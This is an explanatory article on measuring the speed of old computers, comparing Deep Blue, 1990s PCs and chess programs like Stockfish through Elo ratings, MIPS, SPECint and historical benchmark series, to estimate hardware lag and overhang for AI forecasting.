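# Measuring hardware progress through the historical performance of old computers

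## What does it mean to measure an old computer, and why do AI forecasters do it?

The historical performance of a computer is the speed at which it ran programs when it was new. Researchers estimate it by consulting old test results, testing machines that still work, or slowing a modern computer until it runs like an old one. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use these figures because AI improves through both faster machines and better programs, which tend to arrive together. Running a new program at the speed of an old machine helps separate their effects. Chess is well suited to this because playing strength is easy to measure and the date when a computer first beat the world champion in a match is well known.

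In May 1997 Deep Blue, a supercomputer that IBM had built for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. According to IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, it was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls, which give a player about three minutes a move. Under faster controls, with five minutes for the whole game, a computer had beaten a grandmaster as early as 1977.

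That same month, Intel released the 300 MHz Pentium II, a desktop processor priced at $1,981. Could a PC with that processor also have beaten Kasparov if someone had written a better chess program for it?

### Deep Blue's design

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's builders, describes 30 IBM processors, each directing 16 special-purpose chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. One processor, the master, searched the first few moves from the current position and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. Those searched a few moves further and passed their resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few levels. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. During the match, the whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second over searches longer than a minute.

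Other accounts of Deep Blue differ. *Searching for Deep Blue*, a BYTE magazine article (Halfhill, 1997), gives 32 processors and 512 chips. IBM's history also gives 32 processors, and it puts the speed at 200 million positions a second, which the builders describe as typical only of quiet positions. Since sources disagree this much about a computer as famous as Deep Blue, figures for little-known desktop PCs deserve some caution.

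Halfhill put Chessmaster 5000, a leading PC chess program at the time, at 15,000 to 20,000 positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 6,000 to 8,000 times that speed during its match.

### What makes a processor fast

A processor carries out instructions, which are simple commands such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Its clock rate, measured in megahertz (MHz), is how many million cycles it completes per second. Programs and data sit in main memory, which is slow compared with the processor, so designers add a cache, a small, fast memory on or near the processor that holds recently used data.

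Lecture slides from the University of Illinois take the time a program needs to finish as the measure of performance. Martin, in *Performance*, a lecture for another university course, splits that time into three factors:

seconds per program = (instructions per program) × (cycles per instruction) × (seconds per cycle)

The clock rate determines only the last factor. The number of instructions depends on the program, the processor's instruction set and the compiler, which translates the program into instructions. The number of cycles per instruction depends on all of these and on the processor's internal design, and it rises when the processor waits for memory.

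Halfhill's comparison of Deep Blue's processor with the Pentium II shows how misleading clock rate can be. The Pentium II ran at 300 MHz and IBM's processor at 135 MHz, a ratio of 2.2. On SPECint95, the 1995 edition of a standard suite of integer benchmarks (fixed programs used to compare the speed of computers), the Pentium II scored 11.6 and IBM's processor 6.5, a ratio of 1.8. On the companion suite for floating-point arithmetic, which scientists and engineers use, IBM's processor scored 17.3 and the Pentium II 7.2, so the choice of benchmark reverses the ranking. Chess is nearly all integer work, so Halfhill concluded that Deep Blue's general-purpose processors were worse suited to it than those in a high-end desktop PC.

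Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the work that one of Deep Blue's chess chips did on a single position. At 200 million positions a second, that is up to 8 trillion instructions a second, or 8 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). IBM's history of the machine lists its speed as 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second. The two figures differ by a factor of about 700 because they count different things, and floating-point operations have little to do with chess.

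### How a chess program uses the speed

A chess program starts from the position on the board and tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on up to a depth limit. Programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. Each position the program examines is called a node. At the depth limit, the program scores the position, usually in hundredths of a pawn, and then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. A faster computer examines more nodes in three minutes, so it looks further ahead.

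Nodes per second measure how fast a computer runs a particular program, but not how good the program is, because a good program avoids searching most positions. Once it has found one reply that refutes a bad move, it doesn't have to look at the other replies. Hsu says this trick, alpha-beta pruning, roughly doubles the depth a program can reach, provided it tries good moves early. Many programs also store positions they have already examined in memory, in a hash table, so they don't have to search them again. Deep Blue's processors had a hash table, but its chess chips did not.

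Quiescence search illustrates how much a single software improvement can matter. The program follows captures past its depth limit until the position calms down, so that it doesn't stop in the middle of, say, an exchange of queens. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched a program without it that looked four plies deeper. Following the captures multiplies the number of nodes by two to four, while searching four more plies multiplies it by up to a thousand. On those figures, adding quiescence search helped as much as using a computer up to 250 or even 500 times faster.

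### The Elo scale

Chess players and chess programs both have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the score. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player 100 points stronger than the opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%.

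The formula also converts a score into a rating difference. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, or 58%, which corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points. Hsu gives Kasparov's rating as about 2815 and Deep Blue's performance as about 2875, and warns against taking the second number too seriously. The warning is fair, because if Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, the same calculation would have put Deep Blue near 2757.

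Ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players who produced them. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose list is the usual record of PC chess programs, rates programs by their games against other programs. A program rated 2850 on that list may be stronger or weaker than a human grandmaster rated 2850.

### Speed, efficiency and strength

Arguments about old computers often confuse three quantities: the speed of the hardware, the efficiency of the software (how much playing strength a program gets from a given amount of computing), and the playing strength that the two produce together. A match result measures only this combined strength.

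Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. For the 1997 rematch, IBM more than doubled the number of chess chips, from 216 to 480, and redesigned the evaluation function, which scores positions. Halfhill thought the doubled speed made the difference. Campbell and colleagues say they had already judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. Both changes went into the same machine, so nobody can tell from its six games how much each contributed.

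Hsu came closer to a controlled test, partly by accident. In early 1997 the team ran a single chess chip at a reduced clock rate and with a hardware bug, which limited it to 7% to 14% of its normal speed. That was about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The slowed chip won all ten games against two of the top PC programs, and Hsu inferred with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 Elo points stronger in play between machines. Since the chip and the programs searched positions at roughly the same rate, the advantage must have come from what happened at each position. Better software can't account for all of it, because the chip's circuits could evaluate thousands of features of a position in little extra time, whereas a PC program that computed the same features would have examined far fewer positions.

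Hsu's percentages also imply that the fastest PC program examined between 140,000 and 350,000 positions a second, at least seven times Halfhill's figure for Chessmaster. Deep Blue's advantage in node rate falls from several thousandfold over Chessmaster to several hundredfold over this faster program. So node rates are a fair comparison of two computers only if both run the same program.

The long-run record also mixes hardware gains with software gains. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and prospects of AI, found one unusual jump in the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. According to its *Historic trends in chess AI*, the Swedish testers moved some programs to a much faster computer in 2008, just when a strong new version of the program Rybka joined the list. The average program gained 120 points then. Lists that had kept their old hardware also jumped when the new Rybka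 arrived, but by less.

### Hardware lag

Hardware lag is the number of years between two dates: when the hardware would have sufficed for a task, given later software, and when somebody achieved the task on comparable hardware. It takes four inputs. A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as hippke supplied values for the first three in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), which tests Stockfish 8, a strong chess program from 2016:

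1. A performance target. hippke took Kasparov's level as 2850 Elo.
2. The computing that the later program needs to reach the target. For Stockfish 8 the estimate was 68 MIPS.
3. The year when that computing was available. A 486 processor at 100 MHz, which hippke dates to 1994, delivered about 70 MIPS.
4. The year when a computer actually reached the target.

The last input, the year a computer reached the champion's level, causes the most trouble. Because the 486 was used in ordinary desktop PCs, the fair comparison is with the year a program on a PC reached that level. Most people would say 1997, which gives a lag of three years, but that was the year of Deep Blue's win, and Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 custom chips.

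One candidate is the end of 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, 4–2 in Bonn (*World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, a 2006 notice from the world chess federation, FIDE). The German weekly Jungle World reported that the program ran on a computer with two Intel Core 2 Duo processors and 4 GB of memory. A photograph of the screen in Friedel's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (2022) shows a speed of 9.46 million positions a second, about a thirteenth of Deep Blue's match average. The result was partly due to a mistake by Kramnik, who overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game.

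Ratings are based on many more games, and they happen to give the same year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish list and Kasparov, still the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. However, the two ratings come from different pools of players. AI Impacts also points out that winning the 1997 match did not prove Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, although its page on historic trends dates superhuman chess to that match.

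| Event that counts as reaching the target | Year | Lag from 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | 3 years |
| An earlier Fritz draws a match with Kramnik, 4–4 | 2002 | 8 years |
| Rybka passes Kasparov's rating; Deep Fritz beats Kramnik | 2006 | 12 years |

For PCs, 2006 is the most defensible choice. It gives a lag of about twelve years, which fits hippke's own summary of slightly more than ten. The starting date of 1994 is based on Stockfish 8 and would be earlier for a program that needed less computing.

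### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists during a lag like this, when there is enough computing power for a task but not the software to use it well. This is roughly hippke's definition. The term has others, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) recommends defining it at every use or dropping it. One of its objections is that the claim "enough hardware for human-level AI already exists" is empty, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. This objection doesn't apply to the chess measurements, because they are made with a specified program.

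Forecasters care because, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, there could be a great many powerful AI systems soon after the first if the machines to run them already exist. Anders Sandberg made the argument in more detail in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a report of a talk with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, with little left over for copies, and its growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so the right program can run in many copies, or much faster, as soon as it arrives. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for human-level AI that arrives late and changes things gradually.

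Some people have argued from this that AI should be developed quickly, so that the most capable systems would always use a large part of the world's computing and no backlog could build up. One reply, in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, is that training an AI may take far more computing than running it, so that when training ends, the freed hardware could run many copies. Another is that such an AI might discover more efficient algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes up this possibility and argues that AI systems able to automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing.

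For future AI, forecasters can't directly measure how much room there is for better software on existing machines, because the second of the four inputs, the later program, does not exist yet. Some have tried to do without it. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses the human brain in place of the program. It gives a 30% chance that hardware matching the brain's computation at similar cost already existed, 45% that it would come by 2040 and 25% that it would come later. Chess needs no such substitute, since anyone can run Stockfish 8 at the speed of a 486 and see how well it plays.

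## Which yardstick allows computers from different decades to be compared?

For a 1990s PC running chess, the best general yardstick is SPECint, a suite of integer programs that Halfhill used to compare the Pentium II with Deep Blue's processors. But SPECint goes back only to 1989, and no single test covers the whole history of computing. Most calculators of 1920 could only add, and many programs in a modern test suite would not fit in the memory of a 1989 PC. Researchers have therefore used different yardsticks for different periods and joined the results into a single series. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest such series, which runs from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the PCs of 2006.

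| Yardstick | What it measures | What it leaves out | Years with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition time | Time to add two numbers | Everything else | 1900 to 1978 |
| MIPS | Instructions per second | How much work each instruction does | 1944 to the 1990s |
| Knight's index | Instruction times, waits for input and output, memory size | The quality of the software | 1944 to the 1970s |
| Moravec's formula | Addition and multiplication times, number length, memory size | Other instructions, input and output, software | 1900 to the 1990s |
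| Whetstone | Speed on a floating-point program | Most integer work | Mid-1960s onwards |
| Dhrystone | Speed on a short integer program | Floating-point work, heavy use of memory | 1984 onwards |
| SPECint | Speed on a suite of real integer programs | Floating-point work | 1989 onwards |

### Addition time and MIPS

Addition time is a suitable measure for early machines because almost every commercial calculator before the Second World War could only add. The comparison is fair as long as the numbers being added have the same length. In a 1909 test by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, a clerk added a column of figures six times as fast with a calculator as by hand. Addition time is a crude measure, but Nordhaus found that his much broader index of computer power grew at nearly the same rate as addition speed between 1900 and 1978.

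MIPS applies to any computer that runs a program. For a given mix of instructions,

MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10^6)

with the clock rate in cycles per second. A 100 MHz processor that needs 1.4 cycles for the average instruction runs at about 71 MIPS. This covers two of the three factors that determine how long a program takes, but leaves out the number of instructions in the program. A processor with simple instructions needs more of them for the same job, so it can have the higher MIPS rating and still finish later. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, likened MIPS to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute.

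Many published MIPS ratings are relative scores on the Dhrystone program, not counts of instructions per second. Testers divided a computer's Dhrystone score by that of the VAX 11/780, a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer rated at 1 MIPS by convention. The VAX scored 1,657 or 1,758, depending on the version of Dhrystone, so a PC that scored 100,000 would get 60 or 57 MIPS. When hippke credits a 100 MHz 486 with about 70 MIPS, the figure could mean 70 million instructions a second or 70 times the VAX's Dhrystone score, and these two measures can differ.

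MIPS is an even looser measure for special-purpose hardware, where it means the speed a general-purpose computer would need to do the same job. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) rated Deep Blue's chess chips at 3 million MIPS, while Hsu's upper estimate was 8 million.

### Two formulas, and what they do with memory

Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a measure that he could work out from a machine's specifications, without running anything on it. He defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. In the form that Nordhaus gives in the 2007 article, it is

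power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The word length is the number of bits (binary digits) the machine handles as a unit. The top line estimates how much information one operation delivers, and the bottom line is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication.

For example, a machine might have 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory, add in one microsecond and multiply in five. The base-2 logarithm of 640 is 9.3, so the numerator is 6 + 9.3 + 16 = 31.3 bits. The denominator is (7 + 5) / 8 = 1.5 microseconds. Dividing gives a score of 20.9 million bits a second. Doubling the memory adds 1 bit to the numerator and raises the score by 3%, to 21.5 million. On a PC with 32-bit words and 8 megabytes of memory, doubling the memory would raise the score by 2%.

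The ratios between the formula's scores are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Nordhaus's 2002 draft uses the full word length instead of half and multiplies the result by 0.05. For a machine like the one above but 20 times as fast, the draft reports a score of 1 million units, but its formula gives about 31 million. Scores from different versions of the formula should therefore not be compared.

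Kenneth Knight, then an assistant professor at Stanford's business school, published the other formula in 1966. According to Nordhaus's 2007 article, it is

index = 10^6 × [(word length − 7) × memory] / [calculation time + input-output time]

Here, doubling the memory doubles the score, so a computer with twice the memory would rate as highly as one with twice the speed. Knight did not intend that. His own formula has an exponent that the 2007 version lacks:

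index = 10^12 × [(L − 7) × T × W / (32,000 × (36 − 7))]^p / (t_c + t_io)

L is the word length in bits, T is the number of words in memory, and W is an adjustment for machines whose words vary in length. For every million operations, t_c is the number of microseconds the processor spends calculating, and t_io is the number it spends waiting for input and output. The exponent p applies only to the memory term and is 1/2 for scientific work and 1/3 for commercial work. Nordhaus's 2002 draft instead puts a square root over the whole fraction, so doubling a computer's speed would raise its score by only 41%.

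| Version of the formula | Effect of doubling memory | Effect of doubling speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, for the example machine | +3% | +100% |
| Knight, in Nordhaus's 2007 article | +100% | +100% |
| Knight, in Nordhaus's 2002 draft | +41% | +41% |
| Knight's own, scientific work | +41% | +100% |
| Knight's own, commercial work | +26% | +100% |

The slip probably did not affect Nordhaus's results, because he took the ratings of early computers from Knight's studies. But it would mislead anyone who used the 2007 version to rate another machine.

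Knight's exponents are themselves uncertain. He found no way to measure how much memory contributes to performance, so he fitted the formula to the opinions of 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people. His weights for the different instructions have a better basis, because he counted about 15 million operations from more than 100 scientific problems on two IBM computers, and over a million operations from nine business programs on a third. Logic and data-handling instructions made up more than 70% of the operations in both kinds of work, and multiplications made up 6% in the scientific work.

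He rated each computer separately for scientific and commercial work, and the two ratings can rank the same computers in opposite orders. The IBM 701 scored 993 operations a second on scientific work and 616 on commercial work, while the IBM 702 scored 394 and 1,063. The 701 was therefore 2.5 times as fast as the 702 on scientific work but little more than half as fast on commercial work.

Moravec's decision to give memory so little weight is partly justified. He observed that memory and speed have grown in step throughout the history of computing, at roughly one megabyte per MIPS, so a typical fast machine also has a large memory. But a particular PC may still have too little memory for its program, which can matter in chess because of the hash table.

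### Benchmarks that run a program

Whetstone, Dhrystone and SPECint time a computer running a program instead of calculating its speed from a formula. Whetstone was designed to represent the floating-point work of scientists and engineers. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, took 504 Whetstone results from a collection that goes back to the mid-1960s. *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s*, a post on his blog Shape of Code, reports that the program scored higher in Fortran than in Algol 60, its original language. A Whetstone score therefore depends on the language and compiler as well as the computer, so Jones kept only the Fortran results, about 85% of the total. Whetstone is a poor guide to chess performance in any language, because chess is integer work.

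Dhrystone, from 1984, is the integer counterpart. Its workload is closer to that of chess, but it is a short artificial program that makes little demand on memory. By 2002 Nordhaus considered it obsolete.

SPECint uses real programs. The 2000 edition had twelve, including a C compiler, a word processor, an object-oriented database and a chess program. Its overall score weights them equally, so chess counts for one twelfth. Nordhaus objects that the weights in nearly all such suites don't reflect what people use computers for. A chess researcher can avoid this problem by measuring nodes per second instead, but the result applies only to one program.

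SPECint results from before 1995 are missing from the website of SPEC, the organisation that runs the benchmark, because it kept its records on paper at the time. Other groups have preserved some of these results.

### How researchers join the series

SPEC has revised its suite several times, and the same computer can score very differently on two editions. Researchers convert between editions using computers that have scores on both. If a hypothetical PC scored 100 on the old edition and 2.5 on the new one, one new point would be worth 40 old ones. With several such computers, researchers fit a line to the logarithms of the paired scores and use it to convert the rest. This works only if the two editions rank computers in much the same way, and any error in the conversion affects every score converted with it. If a series needed four successive conversions and each was 10% too high, the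 comparison between its first and last editions would be 46% too high.

Benchmarks that rank computers similarly can still give different rates of progress. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared two suites of office and home programs, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, on the same 30 PCs from 1998 and 1999. The logarithms of the scores had a correlation of 0.96, yet performance per dollar rose by 46% a year on SYSmark98 and 27% on WorldBench. The publishers couldn't explain the difference. But on seven machines from 1995 and 1996, SPEC and WorldBench gave almost identical growth.

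Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew by 68% a year on WorldBench and by 86% a year on Nordhaus's own index. Compounded over ten years, the first rate gives a 180-fold improvement and the second nearly 500-fold.

Nordhaus tested his whole chained index by returning to the oldest task, arithmetic. His colleague Ray Fair had a 1.7 GHz Dell PC perform a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. Moravec's formula then put the PC at 4.7 × 10^11 times the speed of manual calculation, while the chained index put it at 4.1 × 10^11. That 15% difference is small for an index with so many links. But the test covered only arithmetic, and since the PC completed nearly two additions per clock cycle, it must have spent almost no time waiting for memory.

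### What the long series show

In Nordhaus's index, one unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. The VAX 11/780 scores about 150 million units. The index covers 253 devices. The fastest PCs of 2006 were about 2 trillion times as fast as the person, and nearly all of that gain came after the Second World War. In a statistical test for a change in the trend, 1944 was the most likely year, though not clearly more likely than the years around it.

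The early part of the series is uncertain. Nordhaus and Weese found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine differed by as much as a factor of three. The rating of an abacus, for example, depends mostly on the operator's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator, which implies about four and a half times the speed of manual calculation. But the lowest grade of the Japanese licensing examination required a speed only about 10% above manual.

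Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, estimates that machines became a thousand times faster than manual methods between 1900 and 1940, whereas Nordhaus puts the gain from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps tenfold. Both find that progress sped up in the 1940s, so their disagreement doesn't undermine the break around 1944, but neither series is reliable for rating a single pre-war machine.

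In later decades, the speed of the median computer depends as much on which computers are on the list as on how fast the technology improved. Nordhaus's median computer became about 25 times as fast from the 1950s to the 1960s and again from the 1960s to the 1970s. It then only doubled in speed by the 1980s, before a 270-fold jump to the 1990s. Hardware was still improving in the 1980s, but that decade's median computer also had half the memory of the 1970s one, which suggests that many small, cheap machines had entered the sample.

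### Jones's two reconstructions

In October 2023 Jones tried another way of combining old ratings. He collected 1,306 of them, covering 1,111 different computers, from four sources: Knight's index, a similar index for machines of the early 1980s, a list of instruction speeds from 1980, and Whetstone. About 20% of the computers in any two sources appeared in both. He then fitted a random-effects model, which in this case amounts to

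log(score) = constant + computer effect + benchmark effect + error

The benchmark effect accounts for differences in scale between sources, leaving an estimate of each computer's speed relative to the others. The model uses all the overlaps at once, so it needs no chain of pairwise conversions. However, it assumes that two benchmarks differ by the same ratio for slow computers as for fast ones. Jones found that the estimates agreed with what he knew about particular pairs of machines, but he had no reliable way to put error margins on the estimates.

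His growth rate for these decades cannot be right. Shape of Code gives it as "a factor of 5.5 faster, annually", which would multiply speed by more than 600 trillion over 20 years, whereas Nordhaus's median computer became about 630 times as fast between the 1950s and the 1970s. Reading the figure as 5.5 times per decade doesn't help, because that is far slower than Nordhaus's 25 times per decade. The relative speeds of individual computers may still be usable.

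Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s*, from March 2026, is more useful for the chess question. In it Jones joins the successive editions of SPECint and fits a growth rate to each:

| Edition introduced | Annual growth in SPECint performance | Time to a tenfold gain at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 26.2% | 9.9 years |
| 1995 | 25.9% | 10.0 years |
| 2000 | 14.2% | 17.3 years |
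| 2007 | 13.9% | 17.7 years |
| 2017 | 10.5% | 23.1 years |

Compounding these rates from 1992 to 2025 gives a factor of about 130, which fits his statement that the average desktop computer was more than 100 times as fast in 2025 as in 1992. The first tenfold increase took about ten years and the second took about twenty.

Other sources show much faster growth in the 1990s. Moravec rated personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, a tenfold gain in four years that would take ten at Jones's rate. Nordhaus's medians imply growth of about 71% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s. Part of the gap is probably because Jones fitted a line through every system with a score, while Moravec described only PCs. MIPS and SPECint also measure different things.

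This disagreement matters for hardware lag. A tenfold error in the estimate of the computing a chess program needs moves the date by four years on Moravec's figures and by ten on Jones's. The starting points also conflict, since hippke puts a 1994 PC at 70 MIPS and Moravec puts PCs at only 30 in 1995. Looking up or measuring the score of a specific model is safer than reading a speed off a trend line.

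### Shared data

Several of these series show similar long-run progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares three that track MIPS, or a similar measure, per dollar since the 1940s. The improvement is tenfold every 5 years in Nordhaus's series and in Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's, and every 5.6 years in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's.

That is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the first two share a source. Much of the data in Nordhaus's first version came from Moravec. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a dataset by Koh and Magee, most of which also came from Moravec. His list is also among the sources for *Exponential Growth of Computing*, another well-known chart, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised. An error in Moravec's list could turn up in four places and look like agreement. Nordhaus wrote in 2002 that some of this data was inaccurate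 and little of it documented, and he set out to check all of it against original sources.

Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate list by John McCallum, so their estimate is the most independent of the three. Nordhaus's 2007 article also relies on McCallum for computers up to 2003, so its series is not an independent check on their estimate. An online table that appears to be a copy of McCallum's list, *cpu performance*, has columns for Knight's index, the 1980 list of instruction speeds that Jones also used, VAX-relative ratings and several editions of SPEC, next to a single column of "normalized performance". Nordhaus, Jones and probably McCallum therefore all depend partly on Knight's ratings of early computers.

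### Adding prices

Many of these series divide performance by price, which introduces further errors. In Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), Jones points out that Knight never explained where he got his prices, at a time when customers rented computers and manufacturers could bargain. Knight also found that performance rose with roughly the square of the price, a pattern known as Grosch's law. Under that law, a computer that cost twice as much did four times the work, so performance per dollar in the 1950s depended heavily on the size of the machine.

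The definition of price can matter even more. AI Impacts noticed that the cost axis of a chart in Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001) differs by about seven orders of magnitude from other sources, such as Moravec, and thought the axis was mislabelled. It repeated the warning on its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, a copy of the data that was used later, and said it had not had time to investigate.

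A likely explanation is that Moravec used the cost of buying a computer, while Nordhaus used the cost of running it for one second. According to *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), Nordhaus charged each computer 10% of its price a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. Those hours contain 7.2 million seconds, so one second on a $1,000 computer costs about $0.00003. That is 36 million times less than the purchase price, or 7.6 orders of magnitude, though the operating costs that Nordhaus also included would narrow the gap. His 2007 figures fit this explanation, because they list a labour cost of 278 hours for a million units of manual calculation, which is the time a person would need for a million computations at one a second. If this is right, the speeds in his dataset are unaffected.

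Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton, of the University of Cambridge, extended the record to 2022. They linked the 2000, 2006 and 2017 editions of SPEC using computers scored on more than one edition, then matched the scores to processor prices. SPEC publishes both a speed score, for how quickly a computer finishes one task, and a rate score, for how many tasks it completes in a given time. The two scores began to diverge around 2005. Heat and power limits had stopped clock rates from rising, so manufacturers were putting several processors, or cores, on one chip instead. Extra cores raise the rate score much more than the speed score.

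Coyle and Hampton express the fall in cost as percentages on a base-10 logarithmic scale, on which 100% a year would mean a tenfold fall. Nordhaus used natural logarithms. Their average of 19.5% for 2000 to 2005 looks like a third of his 60.8% for the years after 1995, but on his scale it would be about 45%. In ordinary terms, the cost of a given amount of computing fell each year by:

| Period | Integer speed | Integer rate | Average of four SPEC measures |
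|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 22% | 44% | 36% |
| 2005–2015 | 13% | 22% | 19% |
| 2015–2022 | 5% | 11% | 3% |

The last average is so low because the cost of floating-point speed rose by about 15% a year after 2015. The fall in the cost of integer speed over that period is small enough to be statistical noise. Coyle and Hampton also caution that SPEC mostly tests high-end servers, so the results may not carry over to home PCs.

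From 2000 to 2022, the cost of computing fell by a little more than a factor of ten on the speed scores and by a factor of nearly a thousand on the rate scores. The speed score is the right one for a chess program that runs on a single core, as programs for the PCs of the 1990s did. A modern program that searches on many cores gets much of the benefit that the rate score measures, so comparing it with an old PC requires stating how many cores the modern program used.

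## How can the speed of an old machine be established today?

To find out how fast Stockfish would have run on a 486, one can test it on a working 486, look up someone else's recorded result, or emulate the 486 in software. A fourth method, throttling, gives the program less time or fewer nodes on a modern computer. This shows how well the program could have played at the old machine's speed, but that speed must already be known.

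| Method | Procedure | What it captures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving machine | Compile the program for the old processor and time it | The whole machine, including its memory | About twofold in informal tests |
| Recorded results | Find a score for the same model and the same program | Whatever the original tester measured | Up to twofold if versions or settings differ |
| Throttling | Cut the program's time or nodes on a fast computer | The effect of speed on the program's results | At least the error in the old machine's speed |
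| Emulation | Run the program on a software model of the machine | Compatibility and, in some models, timing | 7% to 13% for good timing models, over 80% for a bad one |

### Running the program on a surviving machine

Testing on an original PC requires the fewest assumptions because it has the right processor, cache and memory, but it can be hard to get a modern program to start on one. In a 2016 thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, Vinvin asked how fast Stockfish would run on a 33 MHz 486. Another member owned a 486 laptop but had no copy of Stockfish that would run on it.

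A year later hammerklavier, in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, also on TalkChess, reported success after more than two years of failed attempts and a final eight-hour session. Only Stockfish 6 would run on anything older than a Pentium II. Later versions use C++ features introduced in 2011, so they need newer compilers, and programs built with those tend to need a newer version of Windows. Compilers may also use instructions that old processors lack, and bnemias, a forum member who had made similar builds, found that turning those instructions off was not always enough.

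In 2023 hammerklavier, in *My Stockfish Setup!!! 486 dx 75mhz Video!*, added a 75 MHz 486 to the collection. The speeds for Stockfish 6 are:

| Processor | Main memory | Hash table | Nodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 386DX, 33 MHz | 16 MB | 4 MB | about 1,000 |
| Intel 486DX, 33 MHz | 48 MB | 16 MB | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Intel 486DX4, 75 MHz | 12 MB | not stated | about 1,000 |
| AMD 5x86 (a fast 486), 133 MHz | 48 MB | 16 MB | 1,400 to 2,000 |
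| Intel Pentium, 75 MHz | 64 MB | 16 MB | 6,200 to 7,465 |

The Pentium readings agree to within about 20%, but the 486 readings vary much more. On the 33 MHz machine, the program began at 500 nodes a second and reached 1,000 after three minutes, while a later summary of hammerklavier's screenshots gives about 2,000. The AMD chip has four times the clock rate but was no faster than that. Perhaps some of the readings are wrong, or these processors spent most of their time waiting for memory, which a faster processor clock does not speed up. The 75 MHz chip communicated with the rest of the computer at only 25 MHz. Either way, a single reading from a 486 is accurate to within about a factor of two.

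The Pentium's lead over the 486s is also partly due to the compiler. The Pentium ran a build made for it, while the two 486s that hammerklavier tested in 2017 ran a build made for the older 386. Those machines also had more memory than most PCs of their day, as Vinvin remembered 4 to 8 MB as normal for a 486.

Before anyone had run Stockfish on a 486, forum members tried to estimate how fast it would run from other machines. bnemias got 5,000 nodes a second with Stockfish 6 on a 150 MHz embedded processor and considered that chip very close to a 50 MHz 486, which would put a 33 MHz model at about 3,300. hammerklavier used a 133 MHz Pentium II with its cache switched off as a substitute for a 66 MHz 486 and got 6,000. That was at least three times too high, since even the 133 MHz AMD chip later reached no more than 2,000. MikeB made the best estimate for the 33 MHz 486, 1,000 nodes a second,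 by scaling down the speed of another chess program, Crafty, "on the back of a napkin".

### Looking up recorded results

Looking up a score is far easier than restoring a PC. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 follow-up to *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke collected speeds for Stockfish 8 from around the web, keeping to processors that cost less than $1,000:

| Processor | hippke's year | Thousand nodes per second |
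|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6.2 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127 |
| AMD 5950X | 2021 | 71,485 |

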